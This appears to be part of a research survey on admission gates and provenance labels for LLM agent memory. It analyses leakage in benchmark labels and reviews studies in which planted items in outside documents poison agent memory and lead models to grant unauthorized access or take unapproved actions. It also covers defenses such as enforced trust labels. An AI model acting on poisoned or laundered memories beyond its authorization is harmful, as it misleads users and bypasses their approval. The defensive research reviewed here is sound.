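Zahn and Chana attribute the collapse to crowding. A read-time filter can select only from the facts that the search returned, and with enough distractors the correct fact isn't one of them. Their search returned eight passages, so a fact and its six distractors all fit, but with eight distractors one of the nine statements was left out. The researchers had made the distractors very similar to the questions, so the statement left out could well have been the correct fact every time.

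This would put the collapse at eight distractors because the search returned eight passages. A theorem in *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026), a paper on image search, gives the general relation. If a fraction *x* of distractors are more similar to the question than the correct item is, the correct item stays among the top *k* results until the number of distractors reaches roughly

$$N\approx\frac{k}{x}$$

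When retrieval returns eight passages (*k* = 8), eight distractors are enough to push out the correct fact if all of them outrank it, but it takes 16 if only half do. Returning 20 passages would raise the worst-case limit to 20 distractors, but there would be more passages to check.

The other tests had easier distractors, so the filter's performance declined more gradually. On the invented drug facts, it still reached 80.2% with eight distractors per fact. The model could hardly have guessed the numbers in those facts, so the search must have found the correct fact for most of the questions. Zahn and Chana attribute the filter's good results on Wikipedia to the model's own knowledge, which helped it recognize false statements about famous subjects.

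Crowding is still a problem for similarity search. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested it on nearly identical facts, such as one drug's effect on two different targets. The top result was correct only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar candidates. When the system switched to an exact lookup by subject and relation, the top result was always correct. This lookup solves the problem without a write gate when the distractors concern other subjects, but not when two records give different values for the same subject and relation.

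In a separate comparison on the synthetic set, with four distractors per fact, the write gate scored 100% and the read-time filter scored 93.8%. These figures are consistent with eight questions in each of two runs, so the difference would be one answer in 16. Using both methods also scored 93.8%, because the filter sometimes rejected a correct fact. On Wikipedia, using both scored highest, at 98.2%, so there is no good evidence that adding a read-time filter to a gated store does harm.

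The write gate has a clearer advantage in the number of model calls. For each question, the read-time filter needs eight calls to check the passages and one to answer, so 1,000 questions take 9,000 calls. The gated system needs 1,000. Part of this ninefold difference comes from checking each passage in a separate call. A model could rate all eight in one call, which would leave two calls per question. The write gate avoids model calls for scoring only if somebody has already rated the sources.

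### What each signal contributed

Zahn and Chana tried different combinations of signals on the synthetic facts, with ten questions in each of five runs.

| Signals used | Correct answers | Average number of facts stored |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 12.8 |
| Source label only | 100% | 10.0 |
| Reputation and label | 98% | 11.4 |
| Reputation and novelty | 98% | 16.4 |
| Reputation only | 94% | 12.6 |
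| Novelty only | 58% | 15.8 |

The policy that used only the label stored ten facts on average and led to correct answers on every question, so it must have admitted just the ten correct facts. Adding reputation and novelty let in about three distractors without improving the answers. The top five rows differ little, since a score of 98% means one wrong answer in 50 and 94% means three.

Novelty is a much weaker signal, with 21 wrong answers. Its effect probably depends on which version of a fact arrives first, because the gate may reject later versions as repetitions, whether they are true or false. The novelty scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points, which would fit this explanation.

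A test with several agents also favors source information over novelty. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* had teams of six agents, all running on the same model, write to a shared store, and a separate instance of that model answered questions from it. One rule admitted a claim only if it had fresh support from an authoritative type of source and nothing contradicted it. Under this rule, the model repeated a false claim in 6–9% of answers, compared with 22–47% under the other policies that still let it answer questions.

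In the same study, removing duplicates did little to keep false beliefs out of the store. Mem0's deduplication absorbed 67% of the admitted claims from agents running on one model and 86% from agents running on another, but the store contained a false belief in about as many runs as without it.

The source rule admitted only 13–48% of the true claims. It also failed when the experimenters labeled a reworded false claim as an official register document instead of web text, which raised the rate at which the model repeated the claim from 0 to 70%. A source signal helps only to the extent that it is accurate. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found the same with a system that weighted claims by reliability. When the reliability ratings were accurate, the system scored 100, compared with 74.3 for always believing the latest claim. When the most confident claims were the false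 ones, the weighting made the results worse.

### Why a much dirtier store gave nearly the same answers

Zahn and Chana repeated the comparison on Wikipedia without the source label, again with four distractors per fact. The contents of the store changed much more than accuracy, which fell by 1.4 points. They conclude from the small drop in accuracy that the method doesn't depend on the label. The table adds the share of false facts and the F1 of the admission decisions, both calculated from the published counts.

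| Gate | Correct facts stored (of 73) | Distractors stored (of 292) | False share of store | Admission F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 292 | 80% | 0.33 | 85.2% |
| All three signals | 73 | 37 | 34% | 0.80 | 97.8% |
| Reputation and novelty | 72 | 83 | 54% | 0.63 | 96.4% |

Without the label, the gate admitted more than twice as many distractors, and most of what it stored was false. Each of the 73 questions counts for 1.4 points, so losing a single correct fact could account for the whole drop in accuracy. The full gate's score at this ratio also varied from 96.8% to 98.1% across the paper's experiments.

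One reason the answers barely changed is that Claude knows a lot about the subjects of Wikipedia articles. In a pilot of *MemGym* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, models without memory scored 0.70 to 0.85 when the tasks used real names and numbers. After the developers replaced these with invented ones and made some other fixes, the score without memory was 0.113. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 20 models, 4–27% of correct answers weren't supported by the memories the model had retrieved, so a model can score well even if its memory store is poor.

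The amount of noise was also too low to matter. The gate with all three signals left about 0.5 distractors per correct fact, and the gate without the label left slightly more than one. Even at two distractors per correct fact, storing everything gave 98.6% accuracy, so the test could hardly have detected the difference between the two gates.

The extra false facts would probably affect an agent later. It might get questions about things the model doesn't know, summarize the whole store, or add more distractors until they did crowd out correct facts. The ablation also kept the reputation signal, which came from the same assigned metadata as the label, so it doesn't show how well a gate would work on Wikipedia without information about sources.

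### Why A-MAC ranks content type first

Zahn and Chana found that source information was the best signal, whereas removing content type reduced A-MAC's performance the most. The results are compatible because the studies addressed different questions about different candidate memories.

| | Zahn and Chana | A-MAC |
|---|---|---|
| What the gate should keep | True facts | Memories that deserve admission |
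| Candidates | True and false statements of the same kind, from sources of different standing | Statements of many kinds from conversations |
| Signals the other gate lacks | Source reputation, source label | Content type, utility, confidence, recency |
| Main measure | Correct answers | F1 of admission decisions |

The origin of A-MAC's labels is unclear, but Zhang and colleagues describe a competing system's false admissions as memories that nobody will refer to again. This suggests they counted a candidate as worth admitting if it was useful later.

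A signal can help only if it differs between the candidates to keep and those to reject. In the drug test, every candidate is a claim about how strongly a drug binds to a target, so a content-type signal would give true and false claims the same score. In A-MAC's conversations, nearly all the candidates come from the people talking, so a reputation score for each source would do little to separate a lasting preference from a passing mood. Neither study could have identified the other's best signal, because its gate didn't include that signal and its test would have shown little or no benefit from adding it.

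The two studies also measured importance differently. Zhang and colleagues removed one signal at a time, while Zahn and Chana mostly tried signals alone or in pairs. These methods can rank signals differently. On the synthetic facts, removing either the label or novelty lowered the score by 2 points, although the label alone scored 100% and novelty alone 58%. A signal's measured importance also depends on which score is used. On Wikipedia, removing the label lowered admission F1 by 0.17, a larger drop than A-MAC had without content type, but barely changed the share of correct answers.

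An assistant that talks to a user and also reads websites needs to check both the source and the content type of a candidate memory. When the user says "I'm tired today", the statement comes from the best possible source and is true, but is hardly worth storing. A website's false claim about the maximum dose of a drug is the right type of information to keep and would be very useful if true. A gate that checks only the source could store the first, and a gate that checks only the content type could store the second. To test a gate that checks both, researchers would need candidates that vary in source and type, with separate labels for whether each one is true and whether anyone will need it.

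## Verification labels that match the truth by construction

In the test where a source label alone gave perfect answers, Zahn and Chana had assigned the labels themselves, already knowing which facts were true. Constructed labels like these can make a gate look much more accurate than it would be with labels from the outside world.

### How the answer gets into the label

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether source labels help a gate keep false facts out of memory, and builds a test as follows:

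1. The researcher writes ten true statements, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia", and 40 false ones, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".
2. The gate needs a source for each statement, so the researcher attributes the true ones to peer-reviewed publications and the false ones to unverified websites.
3. The gate stores every statement with a peer-reviewed source and rejects the rest.
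4. The store contains ten true statements and no false ones, and the researcher concludes that source labels are a good guide to truth.

The outcome was certain after step 2. If the labels had been "blue" and "green", a gate that stored every blue statement would have done just as well. The test shows that an agent gives better answers from a cleaner store, but it didn't use any peer-reviewed publications, so it can't show how often they are right.

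### A form of data leakage

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of error data leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as introducing information about the target (what the model is meant to predict) that "should not be legitimately available". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a model for predicting high blood pressure that had among its inputs whether the patient took drugs for it, which makes the prediction trivial.

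They found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also reexamined the political science papers that claimed complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much simpler method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were not substantially better in any of these papers.

Unlike the blood-pressure drugs, a source label is a legitimate input, because a paper's peer-review status is often available to a working gate. The problem is that the label matches the truth almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition covers this too, since it includes any relationship that comes from how researchers collected or prepared the data and won't hold in the cases they want to draw conclusions about. They mention a study of autism diagnosis that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. A memory test becomes too easy in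 the same way if it contains no true statements from obscure websites and no false ones from respected journals.

### What Zahn and Chana acknowledge

Zahn and Chana acknowledge that their earlier simulations used a signal computed from the known quality of each fact, which in effect told the gate whether the fact was correct. They replaced it with signals that are available without knowing whether a fact is correct. They therefore describe the new tests as having no "oracle access", meaning that the gate is never given the right answers.

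This accurately describes the gate, but the researchers had the right answers when they prepared the information it reads. They concede in their limitations that the benchmark's metadata matches correctness "by construction", and they call the label's perfect score unsurprising for this reason.

The test with invented drug measurements shows how closely labels could match the truth. The correct numbers were arbitrary, so no journal had published them and no institution had checked them. Any difference in reputation between them and the distractors must have come from the test's design. With 100 correct facts and 800 distractors, 91.3% of the stored facts were correct, so the gate admitted at most about ten distractors, or 1.2% of them. Real source labels are unlikely to identify false claims that reliably.

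*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) acknowledges a similar problem in a system that ranks search results. The system multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a rating for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The test collection had 120 health documents. Ten of them contained false or misleading medical claims, and all ten were labeled as AI-generated or user-generated.

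The paper describes the system's partial success against these ten documents as "structurally expected". The success was small, since misleading documents took up 14 of the 50 top results instead of 16. A low rating only moves a document down the list, so the document can still reach the top five if the collection has few better ones on the topic.

### Why removing one label is not enough

Zahn and Chana's main defense is that the score fell by only 1.4 points when they removed the label on Wikipedia. They conclude that the match between metadata and truth "is not load-bearing". But the gate still had the reputation scores, which may have matched the truth for the same reason.

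The distractors were swapped or invented facts, and none came from a real source. The researchers must have given each one a reputation score, but they don't say how. If a swapped fact had kept its original source, it would have had the same score as a correct fact, because both came from Wikipedia. According to one passage, the gate receives only source labels and novelty, which makes the origin of the reputation scores even less clear. The code might show how the scores were set, but the paper doesn't link to it.

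The contents of the store suggest that reputation still followed the truth closely. Without the label, 72 of the 155 stored facts were correct. Only a fifth of the candidates were correct, so about 31 of the stored facts would have been correct if the remaining signals had been unrelated to truth. Most of the difference probably came from reputation. Novelty could have contributed if correct facts tended to arrive first, but it did poorly on its own in the synthetic test.

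A stronger test of the defense would remove both reputation and the label, or give the distractors the same reputations as the correct facts.

### What happens when labels are only usually right

Suppose a share *t* of true facts and a share *f* of false facts carry a "verified" label, and there are *r* false facts for each true one. If the gate stores everything with the label, the share of stored facts that are true is

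$$\text{precision}=\frac{t}{t+rf}$$

Suppose the gate receives 100 true facts and 400 false ones, with *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05. It stores 95 of the true facts and 20 of the false ones, so its precision is 83%. If it receives 800 false facts instead of 400, it stores 40 of them and its precision falls to 70%.

| Label | Precision, *r* = 1 | Precision, *r* = 4 | Precision, *r* = 8 | True facts rejected |
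|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 1, *f* = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| *t* = 0.95, *f* = 0.05 | 95% | 83% | 70% | 5% |
| *t* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20 | 80% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

A perfect label keeps out every distractor, so a test that uses one can't show the effect of adding more. This helps explain why accuracy in Zahn and Chana's synthetic test stayed at 100% when they raised the number of distractors per fact from two to eight. If the label had been wrong even 5% of the time, the added distractors would have left noticeably more false facts in the store for the agent to retrieve, although the Wikipedia test without the label showed that this doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers.

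A stricter label can keep precision high, but it also makes the gate reject more true facts. Suppose the gate admits only facts from peer-reviewed papers, and 30% of true facts and 1% of false ones come from such papers. With eight false facts for every true one, precision is 79%, but the gate rejects 70% of the true facts. A test in which every true fact has a good label can't measure this loss.

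### When verified sources are wrong

Zahn and Chana did test one kind of label error by putting incorrect facts in some of the verified sources while leaving the sources' high reputations unchanged. The second column below shows the expected accuracy if each incorrect fact caused a wrong answer only to its own question.

| Corruption rate | Expected accuracy | Accuracy with the gate | Accuracy without it |
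|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 4% |
| 5% | 93% | 78% | 4% |
| 10% | 88% | 74% | 2% |
| 20% | 78% | 52% | 6% |
| 30% | 69% | 30% | 0% |

They describe the decline as graceful and note that accuracy falls by about 20 points for every 10 points of corruption. They don't explain why the losses are so much larger than the corruption rate.

Each row is based on only 50 answers, from five runs of ten questions. With one fact per question, a 5% corruption rate would corrupt half a fact per run on average. Chance could explain the gap at that rate, since the standard deviation between runs was 16 points, but the 39-point gap at 30% corruption is too large to be due to chance.

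One possible reason is that false facts also led to wrong answers to other questions. In the main synthetic test, the gated store held only about 13 facts and each search returned eight, so a false fact would have appeared in the context for many questions. Another is that the rate may apply to sources instead of facts, in which case one corrupted source could have supplied several wrong facts.

Zahn and Chana call 5% a realistic rate for curated sources, though they cite no measurement. If they are right, 78% is a better guide than 98% to how the gate would perform. Even 78% may be too high, because they acknowledge that unverified sources sometimes contain correct information, but the test had no correct facts with bad labels for the gate to reject.

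### Tests that would expose the problem

Researchers can check whether a result depends on the labels matching the truth by shuffling the labels among the candidates and leaving the facts and questions unchanged. In the test with ten correct facts and 40 distractors, ten "verified" labels would land on two correct facts and eight distractors on average, so a gate that used only the label would reject most of the correct facts. If accuracy collapses, the original result depended on the match, and the researchers need to show that a similar match exists outside the test.

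Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, uses a related method to check whether a benchmark's results depend on the evidence it supplies. Shao measures how well metadata alone predicts the answers, then replaces each question's evidence with another question's and measures how far accuracy falls. In one dataset built as a warning, accuracy didn't change after the swap, so the system wasn't using the evidence, even though metadata alone reached only 64% of the full system's accuracy.

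The result of a shuffling test also depends on the model. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, shuffling had almost no effect on a simple model based on word frequencies, but it lowered the score of the language model BERT by 37 percentage points. A weak model can therefore make a test look insensitive to evidence that a better model would use. A shuffling test for a memory gate should use a capable model to answer the questions.

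Labels should also come from people who don't know which claims are true. They could rate each source from its name and public record, and the people who check the claims shouldn't see those ratings. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes datasets that give every article the reliability rating of its website. An accurate *Daily Mail* report about a lawsuit counted as unreliable because the site had a low rating. If researchers use a source's rating to decide whether its claims are true, the source will predict "truth" perfectly, and the test will be circular again.

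Testing on unseen sources shows whether a system has just learned which sources had good labels. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to identify unreliable news. It was right 96.9% of the time when the test articles could come from the same sites as the training articles, and 80.4% when they came from other sites. Guessing would have scored 50%. The second figure varied widely between runs, but accuracy fell by more than ten points with every model the researchers tried. A gate that keeps a record for each source should be tested the same way, on sources it has never rated.

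Natural errors also avoid the risk that researchers write false statements that are unusually easy or hard to recognize. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict something else there. It provides a dataset of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent with other Wikipedia text. A gate can't use the website's reputation to choose between two Wikipedia articles that disagree, so these cases would show what its other signals contribute.

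The test should also contain natural proportions of reliable and unreliable claims. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, reliability weighting helped on a benchmark built around contradictions. But on three LoCoMo conversations it did no better than always believing the latest claim, because ordinary conversation rarely contains contradictory claims from unreliable sources.

Finally, researchers should test the gate on true and false claims under both good and bad labels, and report what share of the true claims and what share of the false ones it admits. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* does much of this. Its source rule admitted 48% of true claims and 16% of false ones when the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B.

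With all four models tested, every false admission behind the 16% occurred in scenarios where the experimenters had given a false claim an authoritative label. The overall rate therefore depends on how many such scenarios they included, and is weak evidence of how often real documents have misleading labels.

In a further comparison, the second source was independent and labelled as an official register. The rule stored 95% of false claims and 100% of true ones. When the second source was only a copy without that label, the rule stored no claims, true or false. The rule followed the label almost regardless of the truth, and a single accuracy score could easily have hidden this.

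### When a label should match the truth

A verification label can legitimately match the truth closely if it comes from a check that the gate can run when it decides whether to admit a memory. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the gate can query the airline's system and mark the memory "verified" if the booking exists. A fair test would let the gate run that query and include cases where the airline's system is unavailable or out of date. If the researchers supplied the correct result instead, they would be testing a perfect check that the gate doesn't have.

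The check must also finish before the gate decides. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, warns against using antibiotic prescriptions to predict sepsis, because doctors usually prescribe antibiotics after the diagnosis. Similarly, a test shouldn't give the gate a "verified" label that a fact-checker would add a week later, unless the gate can hold the candidate until then.

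Peer review happens before a paper reaches the gate, so it meets this condition, but it doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. Before relying on it, a developer could have people check a sample of claims from reviewed and unreviewed sources without telling them which is which. The developer could then estimate how often claims from each kind of source are true, which would provide realistic values for the precision formula.

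Constructed labels can still show how much a better signal would help, as long as researchers present the result as an upper limit. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* includes a "lineage oracle", a policy that knows exactly which sources copied which, and states that no real policy could have this information. The oracle rejected every copied claim, but when a second, independent source repeated a false claim, it stored the claim in 19 of 20 cases, so even perfect detection of copying would not have prevented those errors.

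## Keeping and enforcing source labels after admission

A memory can pass the gate with an accurate source label and lose it before the agent needs it. Extraction already rewrites what someone said, and in many systems a language model later consolidates the store by rewriting or merging memories. Suppose a colleague remarks, "I think Alice may have been promoted to administrator." If the store ends up with "Alice is an administrator", a reader can't tell that the claim was a guess or who made it. Liu and Zhao's audit found many kinds of drift between memories and their sources. This kind matters especially for a gate because it removes the information the gate relied on.

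### How hedges and sources disappear

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave hedged remarks of this sort to two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and to a simple store that keeps every message word for word. Both products turned the remarks into flat statements every time, while the verbatim store never did. Kwon also tried four extraction models in Mem0, and each dropped the hedge in at least four of five cases. A third product, Zep, which stores facts as a graph with dates, never turned "probably" into a flat statement in 12 attempts, but it turned 11 of 12 rumors into flat statements and removed the speaker from all 12 attributed claims.

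This can cause harm without an attacker. In some of Kwon's test sessions, Alice was an administrator and then lost the role. Mem0 and LangMem both updated the memory when the conversation mentioned the change. When the change happened outside the conversation, they kept the flat statement that she was an administrator. An agent that relied on that statement wrongly granted 69% of access requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

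*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested the loss of sources on a larger scale, with 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that doesn't entitle the agent to act on it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. The researchers combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven language models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some of the unauthorized claims as if they had more authority than their source gave them. In the remaining one, the model stored none of these claims at all.

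On average, the models left out 74.0% of the unauthorized claims, stored 8.2% with the limits on their use intact, and stored 17.8% without those limits. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost their limits. Much of the apparent safety came from the models leaving claims out. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim as something to keep, the share stored without its limits rose to 55.8%. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement lowered that share to 9.9%.

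### What agents respond to in a stored memory

Keeping the source in the text helps only if the agent takes it into account. Kwon tested this with an agent that can grant, deny or escalate requests for access. In the test, a person named Alice had "viewer" clearance, but the agent's memory gave it as "admin". The table shows how often five models, released between 2024 and early 2026, granted requests that they should have refused.

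| Wording of the false memory | Wrong grants, range over five models |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% |
| Flat statement attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| Flat statement with a forged official source | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0–40% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% figure depends on the mix of requests. It means that the models granted every request the false clearance would have allowed. Four of the five models also treated "reportedly" exactly like an unhedged statement. The confidence of the wording mattered far more than the stated source.

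Kwon then kept the flat statement and added a note that nobody had verified it. In the access test, this "unverified" tag had no effect on two models and reduced wrong grants from 77% to between 18% and 71% on the other three. It also led some models to escalate up to 74% of requests when the memory was correct. A direct instruction not to trust the memory prevented every wrong grant, but the agent then escalated every request, including those it should have decided.

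Adding a second source worked much better. When the agent could also see an official directory with Alice's true clearance, all three models tested decided every request correctly, even without the instruction to distrust the memory. The directory was always right in this test, so the result doesn't show what happens when both sources are wrong.

Changing the extraction prompt also helped. Kwon instructed the extraction model to preserve how certain the speaker had been, which lowered wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10%. The user's confident statements stayed confident, so the agent could still act on them. However, this doesn't protect against someone who confidently writes a false statement.

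A note's date can influence a model more than its source does. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave four small models an outdated note alongside current information. For example, a calendar might list a meeting in Room B while the note listed it in Room A. They varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations (a factorial design). Each figure below is the average change, in percentage points, in how often the model followed the outdated note.

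| Change to the outdated note | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove its "notes" heading | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current information | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Give it an official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The heading only identifies the text as notes and doesn't rate its reliability. An official source had a fairly small effect at every model size, as in Kwon's tests. A later date had the largest effect on the two bigger models, even when the dates differed by only one day. A store that stamps a rewritten memory with the date it was rewritten could therefore make an old fact more convincing. These models are far smaller than the ones most assistants use, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over.

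Adding each item's source and date raised accuracy from 37–49% to 72–95%, with the best results on the larger models. Removing the outdated item raised accuracy to 95–100% on all four models, which supports moving replaced facts out of normal search.

### Visible labels and enforced labels

A model can use a memory's source label when choosing what to do, or the runtime (the program that stores memories and carries out the agent's actions) can use the label to block certain actions regardless of what the model chooses. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared these two approaches on six models in November 2026.

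The agent worked as an office assistant through 60 simulated sessions, handling details such as billing contacts and payment accounts for invented companies. Some outside documents contained planted items that contradicted something the user had said, supplied details the user had never mentioned, or called for an extra action. Each model was tested on 150 planted items over five runs. An item succeeded if it led to a wrong action in any later session.

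| Model | Planted items saved | Success, no defense | Success, visible labels | Success, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 53% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 45% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 43% | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

With no defense, most of the difference between models came from what they saved. The five models other than Llama together saved something from only 34 of 290 bluntly worded planted documents. When the wording was plain, the number saved ranged from 5 of 50 with Haiku to 37 of 50 with Luna. A cautious model can also reject useful facts. Luna saved none of the eight legitimate payment accounts that arrived in documents, and Haiku saved three.

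Visible labels worked when the model had a trusted memory to use. In all 990 cases where the model saw both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one. When only untrusted memories were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on them, but Terra did in 145 of 214 cases and Llama in 347 of 349.

Under enforcement, an untrusted memory could not start an action. If the model tried to use an untrusted value, the runtime showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from confirmations that a simulated user approved by mistake, which happened one time in ten. Llama's figure rose to 15% when the user approved half of the planted values, and the figure was zero for every model when the user approved none.

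### Why Kwon and Motwani got different results

Kwon found that a tag was unreliable, while Motwani found that labels were almost sufficient for four of six models. The results differ partly because the models do. The oldest of Motwani's six, Llama 4 Maverick, behaved much like the models in Kwon's study. But age can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-6.1 Terra is also recent and often acted on memories visibly labeled as untrusted.

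The form of the label also matters, as Zhan and colleagues showed by giving seven models the same claims in different forms. The agent had permission to act on the claim in only half of the cases.

| What the agent saw | Unauthorized actions | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a separate authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
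| Source in the sentence and separate label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Although these models are newer than most of Kwon's, naming the source in the sentence still did little to prevent unauthorized actions. A separate label stating what the memory could authorize was much more effective. When given only the source, the model has to infer whether that source permits the action, and it might not consider this at all. The label's effect also varied by model. With the label alone, GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorized action in 33.1% of cases, and the other six models did so in at most 1.7%.

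Without labels, the newer models in Motwani's study usually acted on whatever they had saved. The five models that saved at least a quarter of the planted items later acted on roughly 65–93% of those they saved. Newer models seem to be better at deciding what to save and at following explicit labels, but they don't work out a memory's missing source from its text.

A developer can test whether a model follows source labels, but the result may not hold after the model is updated. Enforcement doesn't depend on the model following the labels, so it is safer for actions such as payments.

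### What enforcement costs

Motwani ran the same workload without planted items to measure the burden on ordinary users. The table shows the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defense | Visible labels | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
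| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

The figures under enforcement are identical because of the workload. In each run, 105 requests had a known right answer, and the agent needed 15 legitimate facts that had come from outside documents. The first use of each fact required an exchange with the user, which accounts for 15 of the 105 requests, or 14%. After that, the runtime stored the fact as the user's own statement, and no further exchange was needed. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent needs, regardless of how often it uses each one.

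Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user for the detail, whereas Llama proposed the value and triggered about ten confirmation prompts per 100 requests. Confirming a value is easier than supplying one, but it is also easier to do without thinking. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but real users may not.

### When trusted and untrusted memories merge

When labels were visible but not enforced, the careful models interrupted the user more often because of how the store merged memories. If the user had confirmed a supplier's account and the store also held the supplier's email with the same account, the next consolidation merged the two and kept the lower trust level and the earlier expiry date. The user's answer became untrusted, so the agent asked for it again. Under visible labels, 80 of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user concerned a detail the user had already supplied.

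An attacker can make a correct memory untrusted by planting an item that gets merged with it. Under attack, Sonnet could not find the detail it needed in 12% of requests with visible labels, compared with 2% when the runtime enforced the labels by keeping trusted and untrusted memories apart.

Zhan and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem, showing that a cautious rule for merging labels can make the memory nearly useless. When they gave every memory the lowest authority of any source in the conversation, unauthorized actions fell to 5.1%, but so did completed legitimate tasks.

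Labels make it easier to remove planted items later. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that contained a planted item. Without labels, 67–93% of the planted items the agent had saved stayed in the store, because its notes didn't record where they came from. None stayed when the items were labeled. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were also removed.

### Permissions that change over time

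Even a record with a valid source can be wrong about what that source currently allows. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a buyer who may order lunches and coffee from a vendor. The approver later limits this to lunches. A purchasing record then lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the model updating the agent's memory treats this category as part of the permission. As a result, the agent orders refreshments that nobody approved.

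The researchers tested seven models as memory writers on tasks in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance, with no attacker involved. When the writer saw the full history at once and produced structured records, the agent carried out 0.8% of unauthorized requests. When the writer updated the records step by step, without seeing earlier messages again, the agent carried out 27.7%. If the memory wrongly showed that a request was allowed, the agent carried it out 99.0% of the time.

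Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of messages lowered the rate to 4.3%, but used up to three times as much input. The improvement could disappear quickly. In one small test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Filtering the records by source reduced unauthorized actions too, but according to Motwani it cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

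### Keeping the label outside the text

If a language model can rewrite the source along with the fact, the obvious remedy is to store the source where the model can't change it. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, do this with a rule called non-amplification, which prevents rewriting from raising a claim's authority:

$$\mathrm{auth}(q)\le\min_i\ \mathrm{auth}(o_i)$$

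Here *q* is one claim in a memory, and the $o_i$ are the observations that support it. If a claim draws on both the user's words and a web page, it has only the authority of the web page, unless the user explicitly confirms it. The rule applies to each claim separately, so an untrusted claim doesn't lower the authority of other claims in the same memory.

Before the agent acts, a program compares the authority of the relevant claims with the risk of the action. A web page is enough to justify reading something, but a purchase or deletion needs a recorded confirmation from the user. In tests with two small models, adding readable source notes to the memory text did not reduce unauthorized actions, which occurred in 97–100% of cases. No unauthorized actions occurred when the program checked records kept separately from that text.

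In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), a note that the agent writes about an untrusted page inherits the page's low authority, and so does the output of a trusted tool that repeats the page. Otherwise, the agent could summarize an untrusted claim and then treat it as its own knowledge.

The label can come from outside the model that writes the memory. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a separate model identified the message that supported each memory, and a program assigned the label based on who sent that message. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to 0%, while the share of legitimate tasks completed stayed at about 40%.

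Using the label only to rank search results is much less effective. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory system that used labels this way.

The system ranked untrusted memories lower but did not block them. At the original setting, the penalty could offset a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. Planted statements phrased like the question gained 0.32 in similarity, so the defense had no measurable effect. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 32% to 70% when the answers were in trusted memories. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the larger penalty pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell to 4%.

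### Separating evidence from belief

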